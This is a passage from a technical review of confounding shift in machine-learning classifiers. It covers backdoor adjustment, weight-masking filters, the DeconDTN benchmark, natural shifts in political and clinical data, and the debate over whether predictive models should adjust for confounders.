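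They also injected shifts in two confounders at once, using the Yelp reviews. In one task, the confounders were whether the business served food and whether it was in Scotland or Wisconsin. They varied the strength of each confounder's association with the label independently. Backdoor adjustment with v = 1 improved F1 by up to 15% relative to ordinary training and never lowered it by more than 2%. Ordinary training reached an F1 of 0.95 on this task when nothing shifted, so a confounder can reduce accuracy even when a classifier has strong evidence about the label. In a companion task where one of the confounders was the reviewer's gender, adjusting for gender made the predictions slightly worse.

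### Drug abuse in notes from two sources

Ding and colleagues applied the protocol to 4,405 social history sections from the University of Washington and MIMIC-III. They drew 2,000 sections for training and 500 for testing. The training data had the label rates of the two-site example, with α = 0.4. They varied MIMIC-III's share of the notes from 10% to 90% and α in the test data from 0 to 10. They had enough notes for 1,287 of these combinations and repeated each one five times.

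With word features, the adjusted classifier's AUPRC stayed between 0.90 and 0.94, while the ordinary classifier's ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. These figures cover three mixtures, with 30%, 50% and 60% of the notes from MIMIC-III. AUPRC depends on the overall label rate, which ranges from 41% down to 32% across the mixtures, so part of each AUPRC range comes from the mixture rather than the shift. The fairest comparison is therefore between the two classifiers on the same test data.

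On the same test data, the result depended on the direction of the shift. When drug abuse became relatively more common in the MIMIC-III notes, the ordinary classifier soon did worse, and its AUPRC was 0.02 to 0.04 lower at the most extreme shift. When α fell below 0.4, the association from training became even stronger, and the ordinary classifier did better by 0.01 to 0.02. The two-site example predicts this, because a classifier that has learned to associate Washington notes with drug abuse benefits when that association grows.

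The 1,287 settings provide much less information than 1,287 independent tests would, because they all resample the same notes and most of them favour adjustment. Ding and colleagues spaced the values of α evenly between 0 and 10, so only eight were below 0.4. They acknowledge that this spacing could bias the interpretation. A hospital that does not know which way its label rates will move should give both directions equal weight.

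The pattern was similar with Sentence-BERT embeddings, but AUPRC varied more, from 0.82 to 0.94 overall. At the extreme, adjustment raised AUPRC by 0.04 to 0.06. With equal numbers of notes from each source, the adjusted classifier's AUPRC ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, a wider range than with words.

### Do larger language models help?

In a follow-up the same year, Ding and colleagues tested whether embeddings from larger language models are naturally more robust. They averaged the Llama 2 embeddings of each text's parts, using the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions, and fitted a logistic classifier to these averages. They used the drug abuse notes and a hate speech dataset drawn from two sources. The first source consisted of texts that annotators had written or edited to be hard to classify, and 18,969 of its 41,144 texts were hateful. The second was a white supremacist forum, where 1,196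 of 10,703 sentences were hateful.

The table gives the slope of AUPRC against the logarithm of the test-set α. In training, α was 0.33, and the overall positive rates were 48% in the notes and 44% in the hate speech data.

| Text representation | Notes, ordinary | Notes, adjusted | Hate speech, ordinary | Hate speech, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | −0.024 | −0.001 | −0.041 | −0.002 |
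| Sentence-BERT | −0.044 | −0.012 | −0.040 | −0.013 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | −0.024 | 0.001 | −0.039 | −0.017 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | −0.022 | 0.003 | −0.038 | −0.015 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | −0.027 | −0.003 | −0.040 | −0.021 |

Without adjustment, Llama 2 was no more robust than a list of words, and its largest version was no more robust than its smallest. Adjustment almost eliminated the slope for the word list in both tasks. For Llama 2, it almost eliminated the slope in the clinical notes but removed only about half of it in the hate speech task. When Ding and colleagues reversed the training association, so that α was 3, most of the slopes changed sign, as expected.

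A useless classifier also has a slope of zero, so a flat line is not always a good result. On the hate speech data, the word-based classifier had the flattest adjusted line, but its AUPRC was well below that of the classifiers with embeddings, so the less robust classifier was often the better choice.

*Building Robust Text Classification Models under Provenance Shift*, a 2024 doctoral thesis from the University of Washington, tested several kinds of adjustment on three datasets using the same simulation framework. The adjustments could improve robustness and, when the shift was extreme, performance as well.

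### Removing the weights that encode gender

The earlier experiments kept their language models fixed. *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking* (Sheng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead fine-tuned all of BERT to detect dementia from transcripts of speech, without the audio. The confounder was the speaker's gender. One dataset contained 290 people's descriptions of a picture, and the other contained 394 interview transcripts from 70 people.

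Their methods extend the Confounding Filter, which other researchers introduced in 2019 for brain recordings and medical images. The filter first trains a network to predict the disease. It then freezes everything except the layers that make the final classification and trains those to predict the confounder. The weights that change most in this second stage presumably respond to the confounder, so the method sets them to zero in the original disease classifier.

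Sheng and colleagues suspected that a fine-tuned language model stores information about gender in many layers, so they tested two ways of searching more of the network:

- The Extended Confounding Filter unfreezes more and more layers in the second stage, from the last layer back to the first. In each table of weights, it sets the 15% that changed most to zero.
- The Dual Filter fine-tunes two copies of the same pretrained model, one to predict dementia and one to predict gender. It lists the k% of weights that changed most in each copy. It then removes from the dementia model the weights on both lists, those only on the gender list, or the whole gender list.

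The gender models were trained only on people without dementia, so that signs of the disease could not be mistaken for signs of gender. The test transcripts were split evenly between women and men, and also evenly between people with and without dementia. The value of α in testing was always the reciprocal of its value in training, which reversed the association between gender and dementia.

The original filter, which changes only the classification layer, did not remove the bias. The extended version could remove weights from the upper layers with little effect on performance, which dropped when it also removed weights from the lower layers. The model was especially sensitive to changes in the first layer, which represents individual words.

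The Dual Filter's clearest result came from the picture descriptions. In training, about 17% of the women and 83% of the men had dementia, and the test data reversed these rates. The unfiltered model's false positive rate differed by 23 percentage points between women and men. Removing 10% of the weights, all of which appeared on both lists, reduced the difference to 3 points, while AUPRC fell from 0.83 to 0.80.

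That comparison involves very few people. Each test set had 150 transcripts, and in this setting only about 12 came from women without dementia, so one misclassified woman changes the women's false positive rate by about 8 percentage points. The whole improvement in a single test set amounts to two or three women. Each experiment also used 750 transcripts, but the picture dataset had only 290, so Sheng and colleagues had to repeat many of them, which they acknowledge weakens the findings. The 10% is also one point on a curve, and someone who doesn't know how the association will change would have to choose it without seeing that curve.

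AUPRC fell slightly, even though removing a harmful shortcut should improve predictions when the association reverses. This may be because many of the same weights encode both dementia and gender, an explanation Sheng and colleagues support with an analysis of which weights changed. Setting a weight to zero also erases the information it held before fine-tuning. The filters made errors more even between women and men, but these results do not show that they made the classifier better overall.

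### The DeconDTN benchmark

Tan and colleagues released the broadest of these comparisons, the DeconDTN-Toolkit, in May 2026. It includes nineteen methods, counting ordinary training, and its main comparison covers all except backdoor adjustment. None of the nineteen is a margin-control loss.

They used six tasks, five of which appeared in the earlier comparison of backdoor adjustment and ordinary training with BERT. In three tasks, the confounder is the source of the text. One of these uses the drug abuse notes and another uses the hate speech. The third predicts whether a patient died in hospital, and the source is whether the patient was admitted as an emergency or by another route. In the other three tasks, the confounder is an attribute: the patient's sex for deaths in hospital, the genre for pairs of sentences, and whether the comment mentions Black people for toxic comments.

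In every task, half the examples were positive, and the two confounder groups were the same size. In the training data, about 20% of examples were positive in one group and 80% in the other. The main test swapped these rates, and further tests varied α from 0.1 to 10. After sampling, the tasks had between 1,697 and 62,120 examples, with 60% used for training. For each method and task, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with 16 random combinations of settings, chose the best combination on validation data, and repeated the training five times with different random seeds.

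Their main measure is worst-group accuracy, but the groups appear to be the two values of the confounder, not its four combinations with the label. Their measure changes greatly with α, whereas accuracy within each combination should stay about the same, because an injected shift changes only how common each combination is. A classifier that recognised only the source would be right for 80% of each of the two groups before the reversal and 20% after it. With the usual four groups, its worst-group accuracy would be zero both times.

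### Why choosing a better checkpoint did not help

With ordinary training, accuracy on data with the original association was high from the first checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training) onwards. On data with the association reversed, accuracy rose slowly or even declined as training went on. Tan and colleagues found that choosing the checkpoint by its accuracy on the reversed data would not have solved the problem. No checkpoint's accuracy on those data came close to the accuracy on data with the original association.

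That standard is hard to meet, because part of the original accuracy came from the confounder. When the confounder adds information about the label, as it may for deaths in hospital, no classifier that ignores it can match that accuracy. Networks trained on balanced data are a fairer comparison, and they also did better than ordinarily trained networks after the reversal.

In practice, nobody can choose a checkpoint using data from the future. Tan and colleagues chose settings and checkpoints by worst-group accuracy on validation data with the same association as the training data. They used only two groups, and the shortcut is right for 80% of each, so a model that relies on it scores well. That model would score poorly on accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of label and confounder, so a better selection criterion than the benchmark's might still help.

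Across the five runs of ordinary training, worst-group accuracy before the reversal did not predict worst-group accuracy after it. Five runs per task are too few to rule out a relation, but they show that networks with similar validation results can differ considerably after a shift.

The value of α at test predicted worst-group accuracy much better. In the three tasks with sources, a linear fit on log α explained 86% to 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy. Tan and colleagues suggest that hospitals fit such a line before deployment and then estimate performance by monitoring α. Monitoring α requires labels for at least some of the new patients.

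The close fit is largely a matter of arithmetic. If the patients within each combination stay the same, accuracy at a source with positive rate p is

p · TPR + (1 − p) · TNR

where TPR and TNR are the shares of positive and negative cases that the classifier gets right at that source. With equal totals, the two rates are α/(1 + α) and 1/(1 + α), which are nearly straight lines in log α over most of the range. A hospital could therefore measure the four shares once and calculate the loss, as in the earlier example with Bender and colleagues' scanners. Both approaches fail if the patients themselves change.

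### Which methods helped

The table gives worst-group accuracy after the reversal for selected methods. Besides the methods explained earlier, it includes four others:

- LISA trains on mixtures of two examples that share either a source or a label, but not both.
- DFR trains an ordinary network and then refits its final layer on balanced data.
- IRM penalises features for which the best final layer differs between sources.
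- GroupDRO gives more weight to whichever source currently has the higher loss.

| Method | Drug abuse | Death (admission route) | Hate speech | Death (sex) | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Subsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Oversampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
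| LISA | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| DFR | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| IRM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Dual Filter | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| MMD | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| CDANN | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| GroupDRO | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

Subsampling had the highest average in both sets of tasks, 0.65 with sources and 0.62 with attributes, against 0.57 and 0.38 for ordinary training. The next best were oversampling, LISA and DFR, which, like subsampling, balance the training data in some way. Tan and colleagues cite work suggesting that LISA helps largely because the pairs it chooses make the data more balanced, rather than because it mixes those pairs. The other 13 methods averaged between 0.56 and 0.59 with sources and between 0.34 and 0.42 with attributes, so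 none was much better than ordinary training.

GroupDRO fails here because it treats the two sources as its groups. A shortcut that is right for 80% of the examples from each source does not make performance worse on one source than on the other, so GroupDRO does not discourage it. The MMD penalty is not conditioned on the label here, so it also discourages features that predict the label. CDANN avoids this problem in principle but did no better on average than ordinary training.

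Tuning may also have put the more complicated methods at a disadvantage. CDANN has 13 settings and subsampling has two, but each method got only 16 tuning attempts. Models that relied on the shortcut also scored better on the validation data. The benchmark therefore shows that these methods are hard to use well without data from after the shift, but not that they can't work.

Subsampling performed best even though it discarded 60% of the training data, which left only about 400 notes in the task with admission routes. The results probably differ from those on the film reviews for two reasons. Horror was a weak confounder, so balancing could do little to improve the classifier. And a word-based classifier has to learn every coefficient from its training data, whereas BERT already represents language well and needs fewer examples. Oversampling keeps all the data, but a large network can memorise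 the repeated exceptions.

Two versions of AUPRC, a measure of ranking, help explain what balancing does. One uses all test examples together, and the other averages the values for each confounder group. The table shows both after the reversal.

| Task | Pooled, ordinary | Pooled, subsampling | Within groups, ordinary | Within groups, subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
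| Death (admission route) | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Hate speech | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Death (sex) | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Toxic comments | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Subsampling improved the pooled ranking in every task but hardly changed the ranking within groups. The ordinary network could tell toxic comments from harmless ones about as well as the balanced network when both comments mentioned Black people or neither did. Its errors came from scoring one group too high relative to the other. If a hospital knows the source of each new note and has some recent labels, it may therefore be able to correct much of the problem without retraining, by setting a separate cut-off for each source. The nineteen methods do not include this remedy.

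Even with balancing, the best results on the hospital death tasks were close to chance. Performance fell least on the drug abuse notes, perhaps because a reader can usually tell the label from the text. But a clear label was not enough to protect a classifier. Ordinary training scored only 0.36 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, although people can usually do this and the task had by far the most training data.

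### Where backdoor adjustment ranks

The ranking does not include backdoor adjustment, but Tan and colleagues separately report its worst-group accuracy with BERT on five of the six tasks. By that measure, compared with the other 18 methods, it would rank last on drug abuse and toxic comments and near the bottom on sentence pairs, but fifth on hate speech and fourth on predicting death with sex as the confounder. On those last two tasks, the only methods that do better are ones that balance the training data.

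Tuning might have improved these results, but it is unlikely to explain the gap on drug abuse, where backdoor adjustment scored 0.52 and ordinary training scored 0.83. Tan and colleagues still recommend trying backdoor adjustment when a stress test shows a steep decline and there are too few new examples to subsample. The earlier experiments with logistic classifiers support that advice, but this benchmark does not.

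The benchmark covers one training association, in one direction, and one language model, from 2018. It also has only two confounder values per task, and subsampling becomes much harder with more. If notes came from 100 clinics and the rarest combination of clinic and label had five examples, balancing all 200 combinations would leave 1,000 notes, however large the original collection. Tan and colleagues expect this problem with rare illnesses and medications, where most categories have few patients.

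## Evidence from shifts that arose on their own

An injected shift changes only the association between label and confounder, and the change can be large. In Tan and colleagues' benchmark, the correlation between the two went from −0.6 to 0.6. They acknowledge that results from such a controlled design may not hold in other settings. In real data, the association may change much less, and other things usually change too. Butler and colleagues write that shifts affecting both the inputs and their relation to the label are more common than not in healthcare.

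These other changes make losses harder to predict. The formulas that give a classifier's accuracy after an injected shift assume that its accuracy within each combination of label and confounder stays the same, but a new scanner or a looser definition of the disease can change that accuracy. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* measured the overall difference between real datasets from different hospitals and found that it correlated only weakly with the loss of performance.

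*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compares simulated shifts with real ones on chest X-rays. Real changes in scanner affected performance more than real changes in patient demographics. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the effect in all cases for scanners and 83% of cases for demographics.

### A change of government in Canada

Landeiro and Culotta studied two shifts that they did not create. In the first, a classifier had to tell from a politician's speeches whether they were Liberal or Conservative. The confounder was whether their party was in government, since governments and oppositions speak differently whichever party is in power. The Liberals governed during Canada's 36th Parliament and the Conservatives during the 39th, so the correlation between being Liberal and being in government went from 1 to −1, a larger change than any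 they injected. A classifier that labelled all government speeches Liberal and all opposition speeches Conservative would be right about every speech in the 36th Parliament and wrong about every speech in the 39th.

In the 36th Parliament, all Liberals were in government and all Conservatives were in opposition, so backdoor adjustment cannot separate party from role using that data alone. Landeiro and Culotta gradually added politicians from the 39th Parliament to the training data, retrained each classifier and tested it on other politicians from the 39th.

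With five new politicians, subsampling was 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the other methods, even though it could train on eight politicians at most. It keeps equal numbers of all four combinations of party and role, and one of the new combinations had no more than two members. The other methods trained on a large set in which party and role almost always went together.

Backdoor adjustment overtook subsampling once the training data included 58 new politicians. With all 191, it was about 1 point ahead, and ordinary training had caught up with subsampling, so the choice of method mattered most when there were few new labels. The comparison did not include a classifier trained only on the new politicians. Such a classifier could have done well by using the confounder, because its association with the label was the same in the new training data as in the test data.

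### Tweets from the US Congress

The second shift was gradual. Landeiro and Culotta collected 977,000 tweets that members of the US Congress posted between January 2013 and August 2016. The label was the member's party, and the confounder was whether the tweet contained a healthcare keyword. They trained classifiers on four-week periods from late 2013 and tested them on four-week periods from 2014 onwards. They balanced the parties in both the training and test data, and never tested a classifier on members whose tweets it had trained on.

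The correlation between party and topic differed between the training and test data by −0.1 to 0.4 (training minus test), compared with injected differences of up to 1.6. Even so, the F1 of ordinary training fell from 0.785 when there was no difference to 0.64 when the difference was 0.4. Backdoor adjustment with v = 10 did about as well as ordinary training at no difference and about 8 points better at 0.4, and its results varied less over the whole period.

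Adjustment prevented a little over half of the 14.5-point loss. The rest may be due to incomplete adjustment or to other changes, such as changes in political vocabulary over the two and a half years. Landeiro and Culotta grouped the results by the size of the confounding shift rather than by time elapsed, so their effects are hard to separate. This is still the most direct evidence that a modest natural shift can cause a substantial loss and that adjustment can reduce it, but it concerns politicians' tweets and compares only two methods.

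### Age and disease at two American hospitals

One can compare the association between age and disease at different hospitals. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, collected in Boston, and CheXpert, collected at Stanford. An earlier version, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), lists how common each finding was in each age band.

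The table shows the youngest and oldest adults. The last two columns give the correlation between having the finding and being in the older band, calculated from these rates as if both bands were the same size.

| Finding | Boston, ages 18–40 | Boston, ages 80–100 | Stanford, ages 18–40 | Stanford, ages 80–100 | Correlation, Boston | Correlation, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 8.1% | 31.0% | 27.0% | 44.2% | 0.29 | 0.18 |
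| Enlarged heart | 6.8% | 22.9% | 9.1% | 17.9% | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Collapsed lung | 3.6% | 3.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| No finding | 64.0% | 23.3% | 20.5% | 3.7% | −0.41 | −0.26 |

The correlations differ between the hospitals by 0.10 to 0.15, about a tenth of the change in Tan and colleagues' main test, and none changes sign. The overall rates differ much more. Effusion appears on 20.0% of the Boston images and 38.6% of the Stanford images. Moving a classifier from Boston to Stanford would therefore involve a large label shift and a fairly small confounding shift by age.

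Yang and colleagues found statistically significant differences between sites in the disease rates of most demographic groups. With hundreds of thousands of images, even small differences are significant, so the rates are more informative. But they describe two hospitals, and don't show how much the association between demographic group and disease changes at one hospital over time.

### Adding a second hospital's X-rays

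Disease rates can vary more with the hospital than with age. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared four public chest X-ray collections: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH images and Spain's PadChest. Effusion appears on 40.3% of the CheXpert images they used but only 6.0% of the PadChest images. Mixing these two collections in equal numbers would create a correlation of about 0.41 between hospital and effusion.

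Compton and colleagues tested whether such differences lead networks to learn a shortcut. They trained some networks on one hospital's images and others on images from two hospitals together. They then tested both kinds of network on new images from both hospitals and compared their worst-group accuracy over the four combinations of hospital and label. The 12 ordered pairs of hospitals and nine labels gave 108 comparisons, each averaged over three training runs.

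Adding data from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons, even though it made the training data more similar to the test data. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose for images that could be classified correctly from the hospital alone and fell for the others, as expected if the network had learned to use the hospital. The hospital was easy to recognise. A network could identify which of the four hospitals an image came from 73% of the time using only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels at its centre.

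The loss tended to be larger when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original one. A shortcut would explain this pattern, but so would the simpler fact that adding many healthy patients lowers a network's scores in general. With an unchanged cut-off, the network then misses more patients with the disease at both hospitals. The median worst-group accuracy was also very low to begin with, at 0.16 for pneumonia and 0.36 for an enlarged heart.

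Compton and colleagues then balanced the data by discarding negative images from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two rates matched.

| Effect of adding the second hospital without balancing | Comparisons | Balancing improved on the unbalanced pair | Balancing did worse than the unbalanced pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy fell | 47 | 45 | 2 |
| Worst-group accuracy did not fall | 61 | 35 | 26 |

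In the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data had hurt performance, balancing almost always helped, but networks trained on the balanced data from both hospitals beat those trained on a single hospital's data in only 33. In the other 61 cases, balancing often hurt performance, probably because it discarded data. It helped most when the two hospitals' disease rates differed widely. A hospital deciding whether to balance should therefore compare the rates first and also test a network trained only on its own images.

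The association in this experiment arose naturally, but it did not shift, because each hospital's disease rate was the same in the training and test data. The results show that ordinary differences between hospitals are large enough to affect what a network learns, but the experiment did not measure how often those differences change after deployment.

### Whether fixes for demographic shortcuts survive at new hospitals

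Equal error rates across groups protect a classifier against confounding shift only where they hold. Yang and colleagues tested whether equal error rates at one hospital carry over to others. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR to recognise the four findings in the table above, using ordinary training and five alternatives, including resampling, GroupDRO and two forms of adversarial training (DANN and CDANN). They then tested the networks on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

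The main measure was the difference in miss rate between two demographic groups, where the miss rate is the share of diseased patients that the network missed. For the label "no finding", it was the difference in the share of ill patients that the network classified as healthy. With ordinary training, the miss rate for an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. On new images from Boston, GroupDRO and DANN could close this gap with little change in AUC.

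The improvement did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. In all 16 combinations of finding and demographic attribute that Yang and colleagues examined, networks with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere. The gaps between groups were much less predictable. For effusion and age, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations and positive but weak in three more.

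One reason is that moving a network to a new hospital can affect groups of patients differently. A network trained on CheXpert to recognise images with no finding had nearly the same false positive rate for women and men at Stanford. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and by 0.8 for men. Correcting the network at Stanford could not have prevented this, because there was almost no gap there to correct.

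Unequal errors also have causes other than different disease rates. Yang and colleagues rebalanced a test set so that every combination of age and race had the same disease rate, and substantial gaps in error rates remained.

Yang and colleagues compared several rules for choosing a network using only data from the training hospital. Choosing the network whose features contained the least information about patients' demographics gave smaller gaps at new hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, DANN had the smallest average gap. These rankings are less certain than the reported P values, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, suggest. The P values appear to come from comparing resampled averages, whereas the underlying data are 42 overlapping combinations of dataset, finding and attribute.

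DANN was no better than ordinary training in Tan and colleagues' text benchmark. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' result, because they measured how evenly errors were distributed across groups at new hospitals, while Tan and colleagues measured accuracy after a reversal. Neither study shows how DANN would perform if the association between age and disease changed at a hospital already using it.

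### Clinical systems followed over time

Studies from 2025 and 2026 followed classifiers for years but mostly recorded shifts other than confounding shift. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) tested a logistic model on the records of more than 5 million veterans a year. The US Veterans Health Administration uses the model to estimate each patient's risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. The share of flagged patients who were hospitalised or died within that time fell from 18.3% in 2017 to 14.3% in 2021. It was already down to 15.7% in March 2020, so most of the fall came before the period the study used to isolate the effect of the COVID-19 pandemic.

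The outcome rate fell from 3.8% to 3.0% of patients. If the model had kept its original sensitivity and false positive rate, this change alone would have lowered the share to about 14.8%. Label shift therefore explains most of the decline. The average age stayed at 62.1, but Kolla and colleagues do not report whether the outcome rate changed more at some ages than at others.

Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, tested a classifier that detects self-harm in emergency department notes. They had trained it on notes written at a Melbourne hospital between 2012 and 2017, and a youth mental health organisation uses it for public health monitoring in Australia. Its AUPRC was 0.84 both on held-out notes from those years and on 329,655 notes from the next four years, but 0.78 at a regional hospital 150 kilometres away.

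Self-harm was recorded in 1.4% of notes in Melbourne and 1.7% at the regional hospital. A higher rate tends to raise AUPRC, so this difference does not explain the drop. Rozova and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to differences in language and in the cases themselves, which more often involved swallowing medication at the regional hospital. All the training notes came from one hospital, so the classifier could not have learned to associate either hospital with self-harm. The regional result therefore reflects transfer to an unseen site. Performance does not always decline, as it remained stable for four years in Melbourne.

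*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody retrained them or changed their cut-offs during that time. The table compares their validation results with their results from the seventh month onwards. A calibration slope of 1 means the predicted risks are spread correctly, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme.

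| System | AUC at validation | AUC later | Calibration slope at validation | Calibration slope later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical deterioration | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnostic support | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from imaging | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Kopanitsa also examined which changes accompanied the fall in the calibration slope. The standardised coefficients ranged from −0.21 to −0.42 for missing inputs, from −0.07 to −0.18 for the overall outcome rate and from −0.03 to −0.06 for patient demographics. These are associations in only four systems, but they suggest that changes in record-keeping can matter more than changes in the patients. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) explains that if clinicians change when they order a test or what they write down, both the recorded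 inputs and their relation to the outcome can change, even though the patients and their diseases stay the same.

None of the three follow-ups reports P(Y|Z), the outcome rate at each value of a confounder, over time. Tracking demographics and the overall outcome rate separately would miss a shift like the one in the example of New York and Los Angeles Twitter users. The size of natural confounding shifts within a hospital is therefore largely unknown. The Congress tweets and the comparison between Boston and Stanford suggest that the correlation could plausibly change by 0.1 to 0.4, and the Canadian Parliament example shows that it can reverse completely when an institution changes abruptly.

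The three studies also describe no correction for confounders, and no published study appears to have followed a classifier trained with backdoor adjustment or margin control in clinical use. Researchers doing so would need to run an ordinary classifier alongside the adjusted one and record the label rate at each confounder value. They would also have to wait for the labels, which took one day to eight weeks to arrive in Kopanitsa's four systems.

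## When adjusting for a confounder is the wrong choice

Adjusting for a confounder protects a classifier against a shift that may never happen, and it usually lowers accuracy somewhat when there is no shift. Some researchers conclude that people who build predictive models should not adjust for confounders at all.

### The case against adjusting

Dockès and colleagues list "deconfounding" among the false solutions to dataset shift, because a predictive model does not estimate the effect of a treatment. They cite Hernán and Robins, who state in a standard textbook on causal inference that a purely predictive analysis needs no adjustment for confounding. *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* also rejects, as a common misunderstanding, the idea that prediction models include extra variables to avoid confounding bias.

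To test their claim, Dockès and colleagues trained models to predict who smokes, using 90,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study. They then tested the models on 9,000 other participants, who in some configurations were older or younger than the training sample. Regressing age out of the features lowered performance in every configuration, including those where the ages differed.

In one simulation, healthy people's measurements moved along a path as they aged, and ill people's measurements followed a second path slightly to one side. The ill people were older on average, so regressing the measurements on age also removed most of the separation between the ill and the healthy. A flexible classifier trained without this correction learned the boundary between the two paths and worked well on an older population.

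Dockès and colleagues expect the same problem when researchers regress out the site. Tests of ComBat in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024) support this. ComBat removed useful signal when site and label were related, unless it had the test patients' labels, which nobody has at deployment. It brought no meaningful improvement when site and label were unrelated.

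### The assumption that divides the two sides

The UK Biobank test changed the age distribution, P(Z), by sampling people by age. This left the smoking rate at each age, P(Y|Z), unchanged, so the test did not test confounding shift. Landeiro and Culotta agree that a confounder does little harm while its influence stays the same, but they adjust for it because they expect P(Y|Z) to change.

Suppose a disease affects 10% of younger patients and 40% of older ones, the two groups are equally large, and a sign on a scan multiplies the odds of disease by 4 at any age. The scan also shows the patient's age group. The table gives the probability of disease for a patient with the sign.

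| Patient | Ordinary prediction | Backdoor adjustment | Correct if only the age mix changes | Correct if the rate becomes 25% at both ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 31% | 52% | 31% | 57% |
| Older | 73% | 52% | 73% | 57% |

If the only change is that the hospital sees more older patients, the ordinary predictions remain exactly right and the adjusted ones are off by 21 percentage points. If the link between age and disease disappears, the ordinary predictions are off by 26 and 16 points and the adjusted ones by 5.

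One can calculate how far the link must weaken before adjustment pays. Let d be the difference in label rates between the two confounder groups in training and d′ the difference at deployment, with the overall rate unchanged. For a clue T that reveals only the confounder, the correct probability at deployment is

P(Y=1|T) = P(Y=1) + (P(Z=1|T) − P(Z=1)) · d′

Ordinary prediction uses d in place of d′, and full adjustment uses zero. Their errors are therefore proportional to |d′ − d| and |d′|, so adjustment is more accurate only if the difference shrinks to less than half its original size or changes sign.

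The chest X-rays from Boston and Stanford come close to this break-even point. In Boston, the rates of effusion were 8.1% in the youngest adults and 31.0% in the oldest. Correcting them for Stanford's higher overall rate, with both age bands counted equally, gives 18% and 53%. The actual rates at Stanford were 27% and 44%. The corrected rates would therefore be off by about 9 points in each band, and so would predicting 36% for everyone regardless of age.

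Researchers sometimes also adjust for confounders to find out what a measurement adds to what they already know. In *Reliability and predictability of phenotype information from functional connectivity*, the correlation for predictions of physical strength in a brain-imaging dataset fell from 0.6 to 0.1 after adjustment for age and sex. The scans apparently added little information about strength beyond what age and sex could explain. That matters to a neuroscientist, but it does not make the unadjusted predictions wrong, and the paper notes that keeping confounders can be useful, depending on a model's purpose.

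### Stable confounding

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature salience* that learning from confounded associations is "not inherently problematic". They imagine a genetic disposition that causes both the symptoms behind a diagnosis and abnormalities on a scan. The abnormalities do not cause the symptoms, but a classifier can still use them to predict the diagnosis where genetic sequencing is too expensive. Both links are biological, so the association should also hold in other populations.

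By contrast, Clark and colleagues built an unstable association into their data by putting a faint watermark on 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs, as if one photographer preferred dogs. They trained one set of networks on these images and another on images where half the photographs of each species had the watermark.

| Training images | AUC, watermark mostly on dogs | AUC, watermark on half of each | AUC, no watermarks |
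|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Using the watermark gained 0.03 while the association lasted and lost 0.10 when the association disappeared. Clark and colleagues attribute the loss in the last column to a change in P(Z), the share of images taken by the photographer. But P(Y|Z) also changed, because dogs made up 20% of the unmarked images in training and 50% in that test.

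Deciding whether an association is stable requires knowing where it comes from, and maps of influential pixels can't replace that knowledge. Five mapping methods highlighted a watermark whether or not it had been informative in training. Whether it had been informative explained at most 3% of the variation in the importance the methods gave it.

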